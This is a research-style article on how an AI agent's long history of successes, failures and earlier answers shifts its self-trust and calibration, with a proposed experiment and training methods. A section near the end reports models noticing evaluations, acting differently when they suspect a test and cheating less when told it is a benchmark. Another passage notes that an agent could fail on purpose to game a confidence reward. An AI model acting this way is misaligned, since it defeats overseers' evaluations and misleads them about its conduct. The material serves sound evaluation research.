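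Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns also helped it keep going longer. But it needed only the latest total from its history, whereas the sales agent at step 40 may need a detail from step 12.

### Failed actions in an agent's history

The running total is an artificial task, but failed actions also have a lasting effect on an agent. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. In ordinary runs, the model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed commands, and 6.7% when failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks cause more failed commands, which could explain much of that gap.

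To find the effect of the text itself, researchers paused runs partway, inserted extra turns into the history, and let the agent continue from the same situation with the same number of actions left. Some inserted turns were failed commands, and others were neutral turns of the same length.

| Turns inserted | Change in success after failed commands | Change after neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
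| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

(The ranges cover insertions a quarter of the way and halfway through a run.)

With three turns of added text, about two-thirds of the drop occurred even when the text contained no failure. An experimenter who compared a history of failures with no history would have wrongly attributed the whole drop to the failures.

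An agent may also learn from failures that it corrects. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error without help went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. This fits the idea that seeing an earlier correction helps an agent make later ones, though errors that recur may just be easier to fix.

### Wrong drafts that shape the next attempt

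An agent that reviews its own work sees its earlier attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models on problems from eight sets covering mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The models attempted each problem either from scratch or after seeing one or two wrong solutions, which they were told to check first. Seeing wrong solutions typically lowered the open models' accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 20 percentage points.

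The damage from wrong drafts varied widely between models. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 59% to 21% and GPT-5's from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on mathematics. Correct drafts generally helped, so the effect of earlier work depends on whether it was right.

The models kept part of the wrong draft's structure rather than simply copying its answer. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24, and each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Attempts made with the wrong draft in context were closer to that draft than attempts made from scratch.

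Even when the models were told that the draft was wrong, their accuracy on most of the test sets was well below its level without a draft. When the Nemotron models themselves correctly judged the draft to be wrong, they recovered and sometimes did better than from scratch. But in such cases GPT-OSS-20B was right only 28.5% of the time on one competition set, compared with 51.9% without a draft (though the mix of problems differed somewhat). It also got worse when it revised its own answers repeatedly, while a majority vote over separate attempts kept improving.

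This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking protects a model from its past errors, but the tasks differ. A model can work out each new addition without looking at its older answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to examine a wrong solution to the same problem they had to solve. The sales agent will face both situations. Its currency conversion at step 40 is a new problem, so reasoning may protect it from unrelated mistakes at earlier steps. If it then rereads the working behind the $4.18 million figure to look for a mistake, it risks repeating the same reasoning, so it would do better to recalculate the figure from the original orders.

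### Longer contexts and fewer self-checks

Added text can also make a model check less, even if the text is unrelated to the problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, or after an exchange about an unrelated problem. On graduate-level science questions, one earlier exchange shortened Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74%, while its accuracy barely changed (89.6% to 88.7%). On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning became 40% shorter and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.0%. Kimi K2 was an exception, reasoning slightly longer on the mathematics problems after an earlier exchange. In a closer look at two models, performance fell most on medium and hard problems.

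Most of the reasoning the model skipped would normally come after its first possible answer, when it checks its work. To rule out differences in the solutions, the researchers took nearly finished solutions by Qwen3-32B, removed the last few words, and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem. With the Shakespeare, it also used the word "wait", a common sign of a self-check, about half as often.

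Stated confidence rose too. Given the same partial solutions, the model chose the highest confidence score in 62% of cases when the problem stood alone, 78% after an unrelated exchange, and 90% after the Shakespeare plays. The plays are no evidence that the mathematics is right, so the length of the history might partly explain both the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in coding agents and the drop in test queries that Mirtaheri and colleagues observed.

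When Rodionov and colleagues made Gemma 4 31B recheck its olympiad solutions with the plays still in context, its accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the plays before the recheck, its accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. An agent that rechecks its work at step 40 may therefore be less thorough than it would be in a fresh context.

### Runs of one-sided verdicts

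An agent's log often consists of short verdicts, such as "passed", and a run of them might affect the next one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgements about code, online comments and meals. The models judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The history shifted verdicts by about 5 percentage points on average. The shift averaged about 4 points on items where the model always gave the same verdict without a history, and 13.5 points on the items it was least certain about.

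Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would instead raise its estimate of its own reliability from 86% after five verified successes to 98% after fifty. Because the shift was complete after five verdicts, it looks more like picking up a pattern than weighing evidence.

The direction of the shift is less certain. Temkit reports that verdicts shift towards "no" after histories of "no", shift less strongly towards "yes" after histories of "yes", and shift towards "no" even after balanced histories. But by the study's formula, the negative score for histories of "no" would mean a shift away from "no". In a follow-up test on code, histories of "yes" and histories of "no" both made GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B more likely to start their answer with "yes".

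A simpler experiment suggests that the direction does vary. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the first answer as the model's own, with "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and kept everything else the same. That one word changed the model's answer to the second question, but not always in the same direction.

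Armstrong found that the models stored the first answer along a single direction in their internal activations. Pushing the activations towards "yes" along that direction moved the second answer towards "no" for up to 21% of questions in three base models, and for 14% to 49% in the instruction-trained versions. In one model, changing only the general instructions at the start of the conversation reversed the usual effect. These models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason before answering. Still, a developer can't assume that a series of "passed" entries makes an agent more likely to report another pass.

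### Seeing one's own answer

Seeing its own earlier answer to a question can also affect how an agent reconsiders that question. Kumaran and colleagues asked models latitude questions, then either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx" before asking for a final one. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, though it gave the model no new information. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

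In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its right ones, so it was still using the question and not simply copying the earlier answer.

The bias disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed its mind about equally often whether it could see the answer (33.2%) or not (31.3%). Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found a similar effect of authorship with moral dilemmas. Eight models were generally more influenced by a planted opinion when it was described as their own earlier answer than when it was described as a user's or another AI's. The effect was much weaker in newer models, and dilemmas have no correct answer, so the finding may not apply to revenue figures.

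Authorship also affects whether a model corrects mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. It measured this blind spot at 64.5% on average. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the figure comes from 14 open models that don't reason at length, and recommends that models review their work in a separate session.

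Hiding the agent's own answer has a drawback when the agent receives opposing advice, because the model gives that advice too much weight. When another model supposedly disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if its own answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Its final confidence in its first answer was 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian's when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 9 points too high, because its bias toward its own answer more than offset its oversensitivity to criticism. With the answer hidden, even advice from a source that was right half the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question, usually made Gemma switch unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

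### What these effects predict after a streak

Some of these effects depend on whether the earlier work was correct, and others would occur whatever it contained.

| Effect | If the earlier steps are right | If the log looks clean but hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | Accuracy holds up better than it would after errors | Accuracy falls |
| Contextual drag | Earlier attempts at the same problem help | New attempts follow the old mistake |
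| Shorter reasoning in long contexts | Fewer self-checks and higher stated confidence | The same |
| One-sided verdicts | A small shift that doesn't grow after about five verdicts, in a direction that varies | The same |
| Choice-supportive bias | The agent holds on to its answer to the current question | The same |

These predictions conflict about accuracy. After 39 correct steps, the absence of errors should help the agent at step 40, but the length of the history may make it check less. Which effect is larger will depend on the model and on how hard the step is. The effects also change differently as the history grows. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning got steadily shorter as they added text. The effect of one-sided verdicts, however, was as large after five verdicts as after fifty. The choice-supportive bias can occur without a streak, since an agent can see its own latest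 answer at step 1 as well as at step 40.

It could therefore be reasonable or unreasonable for the sales agent to keep its own answer more often after a streak. Suppose the clean history raises its accuracy on this kind of step from 75% to 85%, and the finance table is right 90% of the time. By the two-answer formula for conflicts, the chance that the agent is right when they disagree rises from 25% to 39%. It should then give its own figure more weight, though the table is still more likely to be right. If the long history only shortened its reasoning, the extra confidence would be unjustified.

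### Why length, content and authorship need separate tests

An agent at step 40 differs from the same agent at step 1 in how much text it has read, what that text contains, and how much of it appears as the agent's own. Comparing the two steps can't show which of these differences changed the agent's behaviour. Removing the agent's earlier replies can't show this either, because it also shortens the context and moves the user's messages closer together. When Şenol removed them from conversations in which users revealed mathematics problems piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 69% to 90%, but the improvement might not be due to what the replies contained.

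Each difference needs its own comparison. For a streak, one test would compare a run of successes with neutral text of the same length, and another would compare it with an equally long run that includes some failures. A third would present the same record as either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent's answer to the current question should be equally visible in every condition, because otherwise choice-supportive bias could look like an effect of the streak.

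## How to test whether self-trust stays stable over a long episode

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a streak by varying the agent's record, keeping the final conflict the same, and comparing each choice with the one the evidence supports. Most parts of the following experiment come from published designs, but the combination, the method of giving a streak a known value, and the definition of stability are new.

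### The final conflict

At each step, the agent reads raw orders from two regions and says which region earned more. A program generates the orders, so the experimenter knows the right answer. At the last step, after the agent answers, it sees a summary table that shows the other region earning more. The agent can keep its answer, switch to the table's, or pay for a check that reveals the right answer.

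Beforehand, the experimenter runs the model on each question several times without a history, and sorts the questions into those it always gets right and those it always gets wrong. Barkan and colleagues built their contracts from two similar pools. For a study of preferences, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven paraphrases. With such stable questions, the agent can answer live after any history and nearly always reach the same conflict. If a history changes the answer, the experimenter should report that separately, as an effect on accuracy.

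Half of the final questions come from each pool, so the agent is right in half of the conflicts regardless of its record. Without this balance, a change in how often the agent is right could look like a change in trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people's first trial, before an AI assistant had any record, with their last, after it had built a helpful one. When the person and the assistant disagreed, the assistant was right 63% of the time on the first trial and 49% on the last, so the analysis had to control for which of them was right.

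### What the streak is worth

We can judge an agent's response to a streak only if we know how much evidence the streak provides, so the prompt should state how successes and failures arise. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), eleven models chose between two tools after the more reliable one had failed once by chance. They picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had a lesson in memory that the same model had written about the failure, and 0.4% of the time when they had an irrelevant note. The lesson raised that rate by about 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent, and by 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, avoiding the more reliable tool wasn't clearly a mistake, because a recent failure can be a sign of a lasting fault.

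In the proposed experiment, the prompt states that the model's success rate on these questions varies between projects, with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. It also states that an audit found 850 (or 950) of the table's last 1,000 entries correct, and that the table's errors are independent of the agent's. The prior for the agent is then worth ten trials, and *n* verified successes raise its estimated reliability to (7 + *n*) / (10 + *n*). Suppose an error costs 10:

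| Verified successes | Agent's estimated reliability | Table 85% reliable: chance the agent is right | Table 85% reliable: value of a perfect check | Table 95% reliable: chance the agent is right | Table 95% reliable: value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 29% | 2.9 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 41% | 4.1 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 61% | 3.9 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 73% | 2.7 | 45% | 4.5 |
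| 400 | 0.993 | 96% | 0.4 | 88% | 1.2 |

A streak of *n* successes multiplies the odds that the agent is right by 1 + *n*/7, however reliable the table is, but the streak length at which the best choice changes depends on the table's record. If the agent can't check, it should start keeping its own answer over the weaker table's after more than 10 successes, and over the stronger table's after more than 50.

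A longer streak can also make a check more valuable. Against the stronger table, the value of a check rises from 1.1 to 4.5 over the first 40 successes, because the two sides become more evenly matched. An agent that checks fewer conflicts after 40 successes may therefore be making a mistake.

The experimenter makes the statement about projects true by weighting the results. For example, after 20 successes against the weaker table, conflicts in which the agent is right get 61% of the weight and the rest get 39%. The questions stay the same in every condition.

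### What to vary

| Factor | Settings | Effect that the evidence warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the agent's streak | 5, 20, 40 or 400 | Multiplies the agent's odds by 1 + *n*/7 |
| Source's record | 850 or 950 correct out of 1,000 | The better record divides the agent's odds by about 3.4 |
| Verification | An independent check confirms each step, or only the agent marks it done | Self-judged steps add nothing if the agent approves right and wrong answers equally often |
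| Resemblance | Earlier steps are also revenue comparisons, or they are date repairs | Date repairs add nothing if the prompt states that the two success rates are unrelated |
| Which side is right | The agent or the table | None, unless the question itself gives a clue |

Testing every combination of settings requires 64 conditions. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) used a smaller version of this design to study how agents use outdated notes. It tested all 16 combinations of four features of a note, each switched on or off, so it could average each feature's effect over the settings of the others. One effect depended on model size: putting the outdated note first increased reliance on it in a model with 0.6 billion parameters but reduced reliance in models with 4 and 8 billion. An experimenter should therefore analyse each model separately.

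### Four controls

The no-history run, which Chen used as a baseline, shows how the model handles the final conflict with no earlier steps in its context.

A neutral history is as long as the streak but contains no successes or failures. For example, the agent might reformat tables while nobody scores the result. Zhang and colleagues used empty exchanges for this purpose, and Temkit used histories with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts. Comparing these runs with the other two separates the effect of extra text from the effect of the successes.

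In another control, the prompt should attribute the same history to another copy of the same model. The record then justifies the same change in trust, so any difference in behaviour comes from authorship. A smaller change might be reasonable if the history came from an unrelated agent.

The last control changes the agent's reliability midway. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent schedules a job in one domain, a second job in another, and a third back in the first. A software change after the first job affects only the first domain, so the agent has to judge how much weight to give the first result when it reaches the third job. In this test, the prompt could include a notice after 20 successes that the order format has changed and that success rates before and after the change are unrelated. Suppose the agent then has three successes and two failures. It should estimate its reliability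 at 10/15, or 67%, which gives it a 26% chance of being right when it disagrees with the weaker table. If it pooled all 25 outcomes, it would estimate its reliability at 86% and narrowly prefer its own answer.

### What to measure

The rate of siding with oneself is the share of conflicts where the agent's final answer is its own. The experimenter should report this rate separately for conflicts where the agent is right and conflicts where the table is right, since a good agent keeps its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

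To fit the prior weight, the experimenter needs the agent's odds before and after it sees the table. Asking the agent for its odds might affect its decision, so the experimenter can question a copy of the run at each point and then discard the copy. Fitting the weight separately at each streak length shows whether a streak changes the weight or only raises the initial odds.

Stated confidence should match accuracy in every part of the episode. Zhang and colleagues divide conversations into stretches, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps. An agent might be right 80% of the time throughout an episode but state 70% confidence in the first half and 90% in the second. Its error by this measure is 10 percentage points, though it would look perfectly calibrated if confidence and accuracy were averaged over the whole episode.

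The experimenter also counts the checks the agent buys and compares them with the checks worth buying. If a check costs 3, the agent should buy one after 20 successes against either table. After 40 successes, it should buy one only against the stronger table.

Finally, expected loss relative to the Bayesian answer puts all mistakes on one scale by subtracting the expected loss of the best action from that of the agent's action. After 40 successes against the weaker table, the expected loss is 2.7 if the agent keeps its own answer, 3 if it checks, and 7.3 if it adopts the table's answer. An unneeded check therefore adds 0.3, and wrongly deferring adds 4.7. Chu and Huang divide this excess by the difference in expected loss between the worst and best actions to compare tasks with different stakes. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 8.0%.

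### Stability means making the warranted update

An agent's self-trust is stable if its odds for its own answer change by the factor that the record warrants. The experimenter can compare the two changes as logarithms:

*b* = log(odds after the streak / odds with no history) / log(1 + *n*/7)

The odds here are the ones the agent assigns to its own answer after seeing the table. A *b* of 1 means the agent updated as much as the streak warrants, 0 means it didn't respond, and anything above 1 means it overreacted. Suppose an agent's confidence in its own answer is 20% with no history and 35% after 20 verified successes. Its odds have grown by a factor of 2.2, but the streak warrants a factor of 3.9, so *b* is about 0.57.

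This measure distinguishes a change in self-trust from a constant bias. An agent that always gives its own answer half the odds it deserves would still have a *b* of 1. Its self-trust would be stable, but the agent would be too deferential, and this bias would appear in its expected loss.

A test that rewards unchanging behaviour can give a perfect score to an agent that is badly wrong. Suppose an agent always adopts the answer from the table that is 85% reliable. With no history, this is the best policy and has an expected loss of 2.9. After 40 verified successes, the agent loses 7.3 per conflict when it could lose 2.7, and after 400 it loses 9.6 when it could lose 0.4.

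If the agent has only marked its own steps as done, or if the 400 successes were all date repairs, the warranted update may be zero. In that case the agent's response should not change. The formula for *b* would then divide by zero, so the experimenter should report the change in log-odds itself. Chu and Huang's pairs of histories included both kinds of case.

### How many conflicts the test needs

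Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in siding with oneself from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. With *p*₁ = 0.4, *p*₂ = 0.5 and their average *p̄* = 0.45, the number of conflicts needed in each condition is

(1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 390

A rise of half that size, from 40% to 45%, would need about 1,530 per condition.

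This assumes that the conflicts are independent, so running 39 questions ten times each gives less information than running 390 questions once. If the model makes the same choice every time it sees a question, the repeats add no information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between them. Temkit estimated a correlation of 0.066 between shifts in verdict on the same item. At that value, ten runs per question would raise the required sample size from 390 to about 620.

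Asking the same questions in both conditions can reduce the number needed, because each question is compared with itself. Suppose a streak makes the agent switch to its own answer on 14% of questions and away from it on 4%. The net rise is still 10 percentage points, but about 140 questions would be enough to detect it.

Testing whether a verified streak has more effect than a self-judged one is harder, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting a 10-point gap between the two effects takes about 780 conflicts in each of four conditions, or roughly 3,100 in all. An experiment large enough to show that streaks matter may be too small to show that agents respond more to verified ones.

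### Histories the model didn't write

The quickest way to create a streak is to write one and insert it as the agent's own earlier turns, but a model may notice. When Wang and colleagues inserted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model identified 9% to 35% of the insertions when asked, with no false alarms. After a complete invented reply, it returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still saying that the reply was its own. So an experimenter can't assume that an inserted streak had the intended effect just because the model didn't object to it.

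Scripted records can also create a false streak effect. When shown records of coding tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the successful attempts as their own than the failed ones. A scripted run of successes might therefore affect a model more than a scripted mixed record only because the model accepts it as its own work. The software can also reveal that a record is scripted. When one program reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added hidden formatting tags, which Claude Opus 4.5 cited as a clue to who had written the messages.

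The proposed experiment draws the streak from questions the model answers correctly, so the successes don't have to be scripted. The experimenter can save a run after 5, 20, 40 and 400 steps and present the final conflict at each point. Several runs are better than one, because the quirks of a single history would affect every conflict that follows it.

### Easy questions and inconsistent confidence

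Questions that the model always gets right will often be easier than the rest. If they also look easier, an agent that discounts its streak before a hard final question is being sensible but would lose points on the test. To check whether they look easier, the experimenter can ask a fresh copy of the model how likely it is to answer each question correctly. If these estimates separate the always-correct questions from the rest with an AUROC near 0.5, the two groups look alike to the model. If the AUROC is 0.8, the reference answer should take the estimates into account.

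Using only stable questions may understate the effect of the history, because the histories in Temkit's study had more effect on items the model was uncertain about. A separate set of less stable questions would show whether this happens in the main test, and would also give a wider range of initial odds for fitting the prior weight.

An agent's stated confidence may not match its actions. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 3 for a check, the agent should keep its answer when it is more than 70% confident in that answer, adopt the table's answer when it is less than 30% confident, and check in between. The experimenter can count how often the agent's choice contradicts the confidence it just stated. If a streak changes the stated confidence but not the choices, it has affected only the agent's self-reports.

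### Models that suspect a test

A perfect record of 400 steps followed by a sudden contradiction could easily look like a test to the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines leading models before release. In December 2026, its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

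A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic said little about the size or direction of the effects. Test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

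A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance, but telling them the evaluation's correct objective or an incorrect one shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. If a table contradicts a model's answer, the model might keep its answer if it suspects a test of gullibility, but defer to the table if it suspects a test of overconfidence.

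If suspicion is equally common in every condition, much of its effect will cancel out when the experimenter compares them. Suspicion that grows with the streak is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent is suspicious in 20% of runs after a short history and 60% after a long one, and sides with itself 25 percentage points less often when suspicious. The increase in suspicion would then make the agent side with itself 10 points less often overall, enough to hide a rise from 40% to 50%.

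Experimenters can check whether the model's suspicion of being tested explains the effect of a streak by adding a cue to some runs at every streak length. The cue could be a statement that the task is a benchmark, that the benchmark measures resistance to bad tools, or that it measures willingness to accept correction. If the streak has the same effect with every cue and with none, suspicion is a less likely explanation. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed a test is a weaker control because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains, the answer doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was working.

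Models can differ sharply in how they respond to such cues. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative test that added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experimenter should therefore repeat the cue control for each new model.

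The remaining safeguard is to compare the test results with ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. A developer could check real logs of conflicts that someone later resolved to see whether agents sided with their own reasoning more often after long streaks of verified successes. Those conflicts would vary in difficulty and in which side was right, so they couldn't replace the experiment, but they could show whether its results hold outside a test.

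## How to train stable self-trust and keep a usable record

Developers can help an agent that fails the stability test by training the model to state its confidence honestly and use its history properly, or by leaving the model unchanged and giving it a better record to read.

### Why a reward for success isn't enough

Agents usually learn their skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the text that earned high rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for solving a task and 0 for failing. If an agent has a 20% chance of success, its expected reward is 0.2 whether it states 20% confidence or 90%, so training doesn't favor the accurate figure.

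A proper scoring rule is one that gives the highest expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score becomes such a reward if we subtract it from 1:

*r* = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *Y* is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *c* = *p*.

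| True chance of success | Expected reward for success, at any stated confidence | Expected Brier reward for stating 90% | Expected Brier reward for stating the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The Brier reward can't replace the reward for success, because an agent could then get the maximum reward by failing on purpose and predicting that it would fail. If the two rewards have equal weight, an agent that honestly reports its probability of success, *p*, expects a total of 1 + *p*². This total rises with *p*, so failing on purpose never increases it. If the Brier reward has more weight, failing on purpose can increase the expected total on tasks that the agent is unlikely to solve.

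### Scoring every step against the result of the episode

Hathidara used both rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at every step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The live version uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Each attempt's final result labels all of its steps, so nobody has to judge individual steps.

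Suppose the agent attempts a task six times and succeeds twice. The average success rate is 0.33, so each step of a failed attempt starts with a score of −0.33. If the agent stated 80% confidence at one of those steps, its Brier reward is 0.36. If it stated 30%, the reward is 0.91. Subtracting the group's average reward of 0.70 gives −0.34 and +0.21, which bring the total scores to −0.67 and −0.12. Training makes both steps less likely because the attempt failed, but it discourages the overconfident one much more.

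Hathidara first trained the model on recordings from ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. On WebShop, training without a reward for confidence reached only 0.56.

Part of the improvement came from the agent's position in the episode. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed the part of confidence that these two features could explain, the trained model still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model scored close to chance.

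Six reward formulas gave similar AUROCs on WebShop, including one based on absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. But AUROC measures only how well the confidence scores rank successes above failures. Under a reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, an agent with a 70% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%, and one with a 30% chance does so by stating 0%. An agent trained on this reward can therefore learn to rank its chances while stating probabilities that are badly wrong.

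When Hathidara trained a live agent in ALFWorld, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. This measure groups steps by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success across the groups. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error.

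Two versions of the reward also included a bonus of 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*), which keeps confidence away from 0% and 100%. With this bonus added to the basic Brier reward, an agent with a 5% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating 18% confidence. That may be why these versions ended with about twice the calibration error of the other two.

The live agent also got better at distinguishing successes from failures early on. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49%, while the agent's overall success rate stayed at about 20%.

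That improvement was mostly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, he found no detectable improvement in ALFWorld. In TextWorld he found some over the first three steps, but it disappeared over the full episode. This matters for self-trust because a streak within an episode is partly evidence about how the current attempt is going, and the agent may not have learned to use it.

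None of the main experiments varied the agent's streak, compared verified with self-judged successes, or gave the agent a source that contradicted it. A developer could add such cases to the training. In the experiment proposed earlier, 20 verified successes should raise the agent's confidence in its own answer from 29% to 61% when it conflicts with the weaker table. An agent that always states 29% would lose about 0.10 in expected Brier reward on each such conflict, as would an agent that moves to 61% after 20 self-judged successes that carry no information.

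The training would also need to include hard steps after long streaks. If long streaks came only from easy projects, the agent could learn to treat a long history as a sign that the next step is easy, and it would be overconfident at its first currency conversion.

### Calibrating each turn of a conversation

A model that is well calibrated when it first answers can become badly calibrated later in the conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. On three sets of questions, its calibration error rose by 20, 14 and 10 percentage points between the first turn and the second. In 24% of the conversations where the model's confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

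Their remedy, MTCal, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. For each turn, the researchers group the model's answers by their original confidence, calculate each group's accuracy, and train the network to predict it. If answers with 80% confidence are right 75% of the time on the first turn but 50% of the time on the second, the network is trained to predict 75% for the first turn and 50% for the second.

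On one set of questions, MTCal lowered Llama's second-turn calibration error from 26% to 2%. The Brier score over the whole conversation improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, which suggests that MTCal mainly corrected the level of confidence and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The method could also correct confidence that rises too far after a streak, but the developer would need verified answers that follow streaks of different lengths, because there is no reason to expect a network trained only on persuasion to handle streaks correctly.

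### Learning to use a source's history

Training on final answers can teach a model to ignore track records even when they are in its prompt. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five rounds of history from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. After training the models, they swapped the peers' roles on the current question. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse, but on coding questions with the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 89.2%. It was judging the peers by their current answers. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 32%.

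Epistemic Context Learning splits the decision into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history, writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one, earning a reward if the choice is right. In the second, it receives its profiles, the new question and the peers' current answers, and earns a reward for answering correctly.

When the model could see only the peers' answers, ordinary training reached 75.7% accuracy on the coding questions. Splitting the decision raised this to 77.0%, and adding the reward for naming the reliable peer raised it to 89.2%. When Zhou and colleagues added the naming reward without splitting the decision, accuracy fell to 55.4%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

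Larger models benefited from the two stages even without training. In a test where one peer was correct and three gave plausible wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 90% to 100%, though the test had only 40 questions.

However, the two-stage method can hurt performance when a peer's reliability changes. Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40 percentage points with this method when the trusted peer gave a wrong answer and a previously unreliable peer gave the right one. The model was using the history as intended, but it gave too much weight to a perfect record of five rounds. Training should therefore include peers whose reliability changes and peers that are usually right but sometimes wrong.

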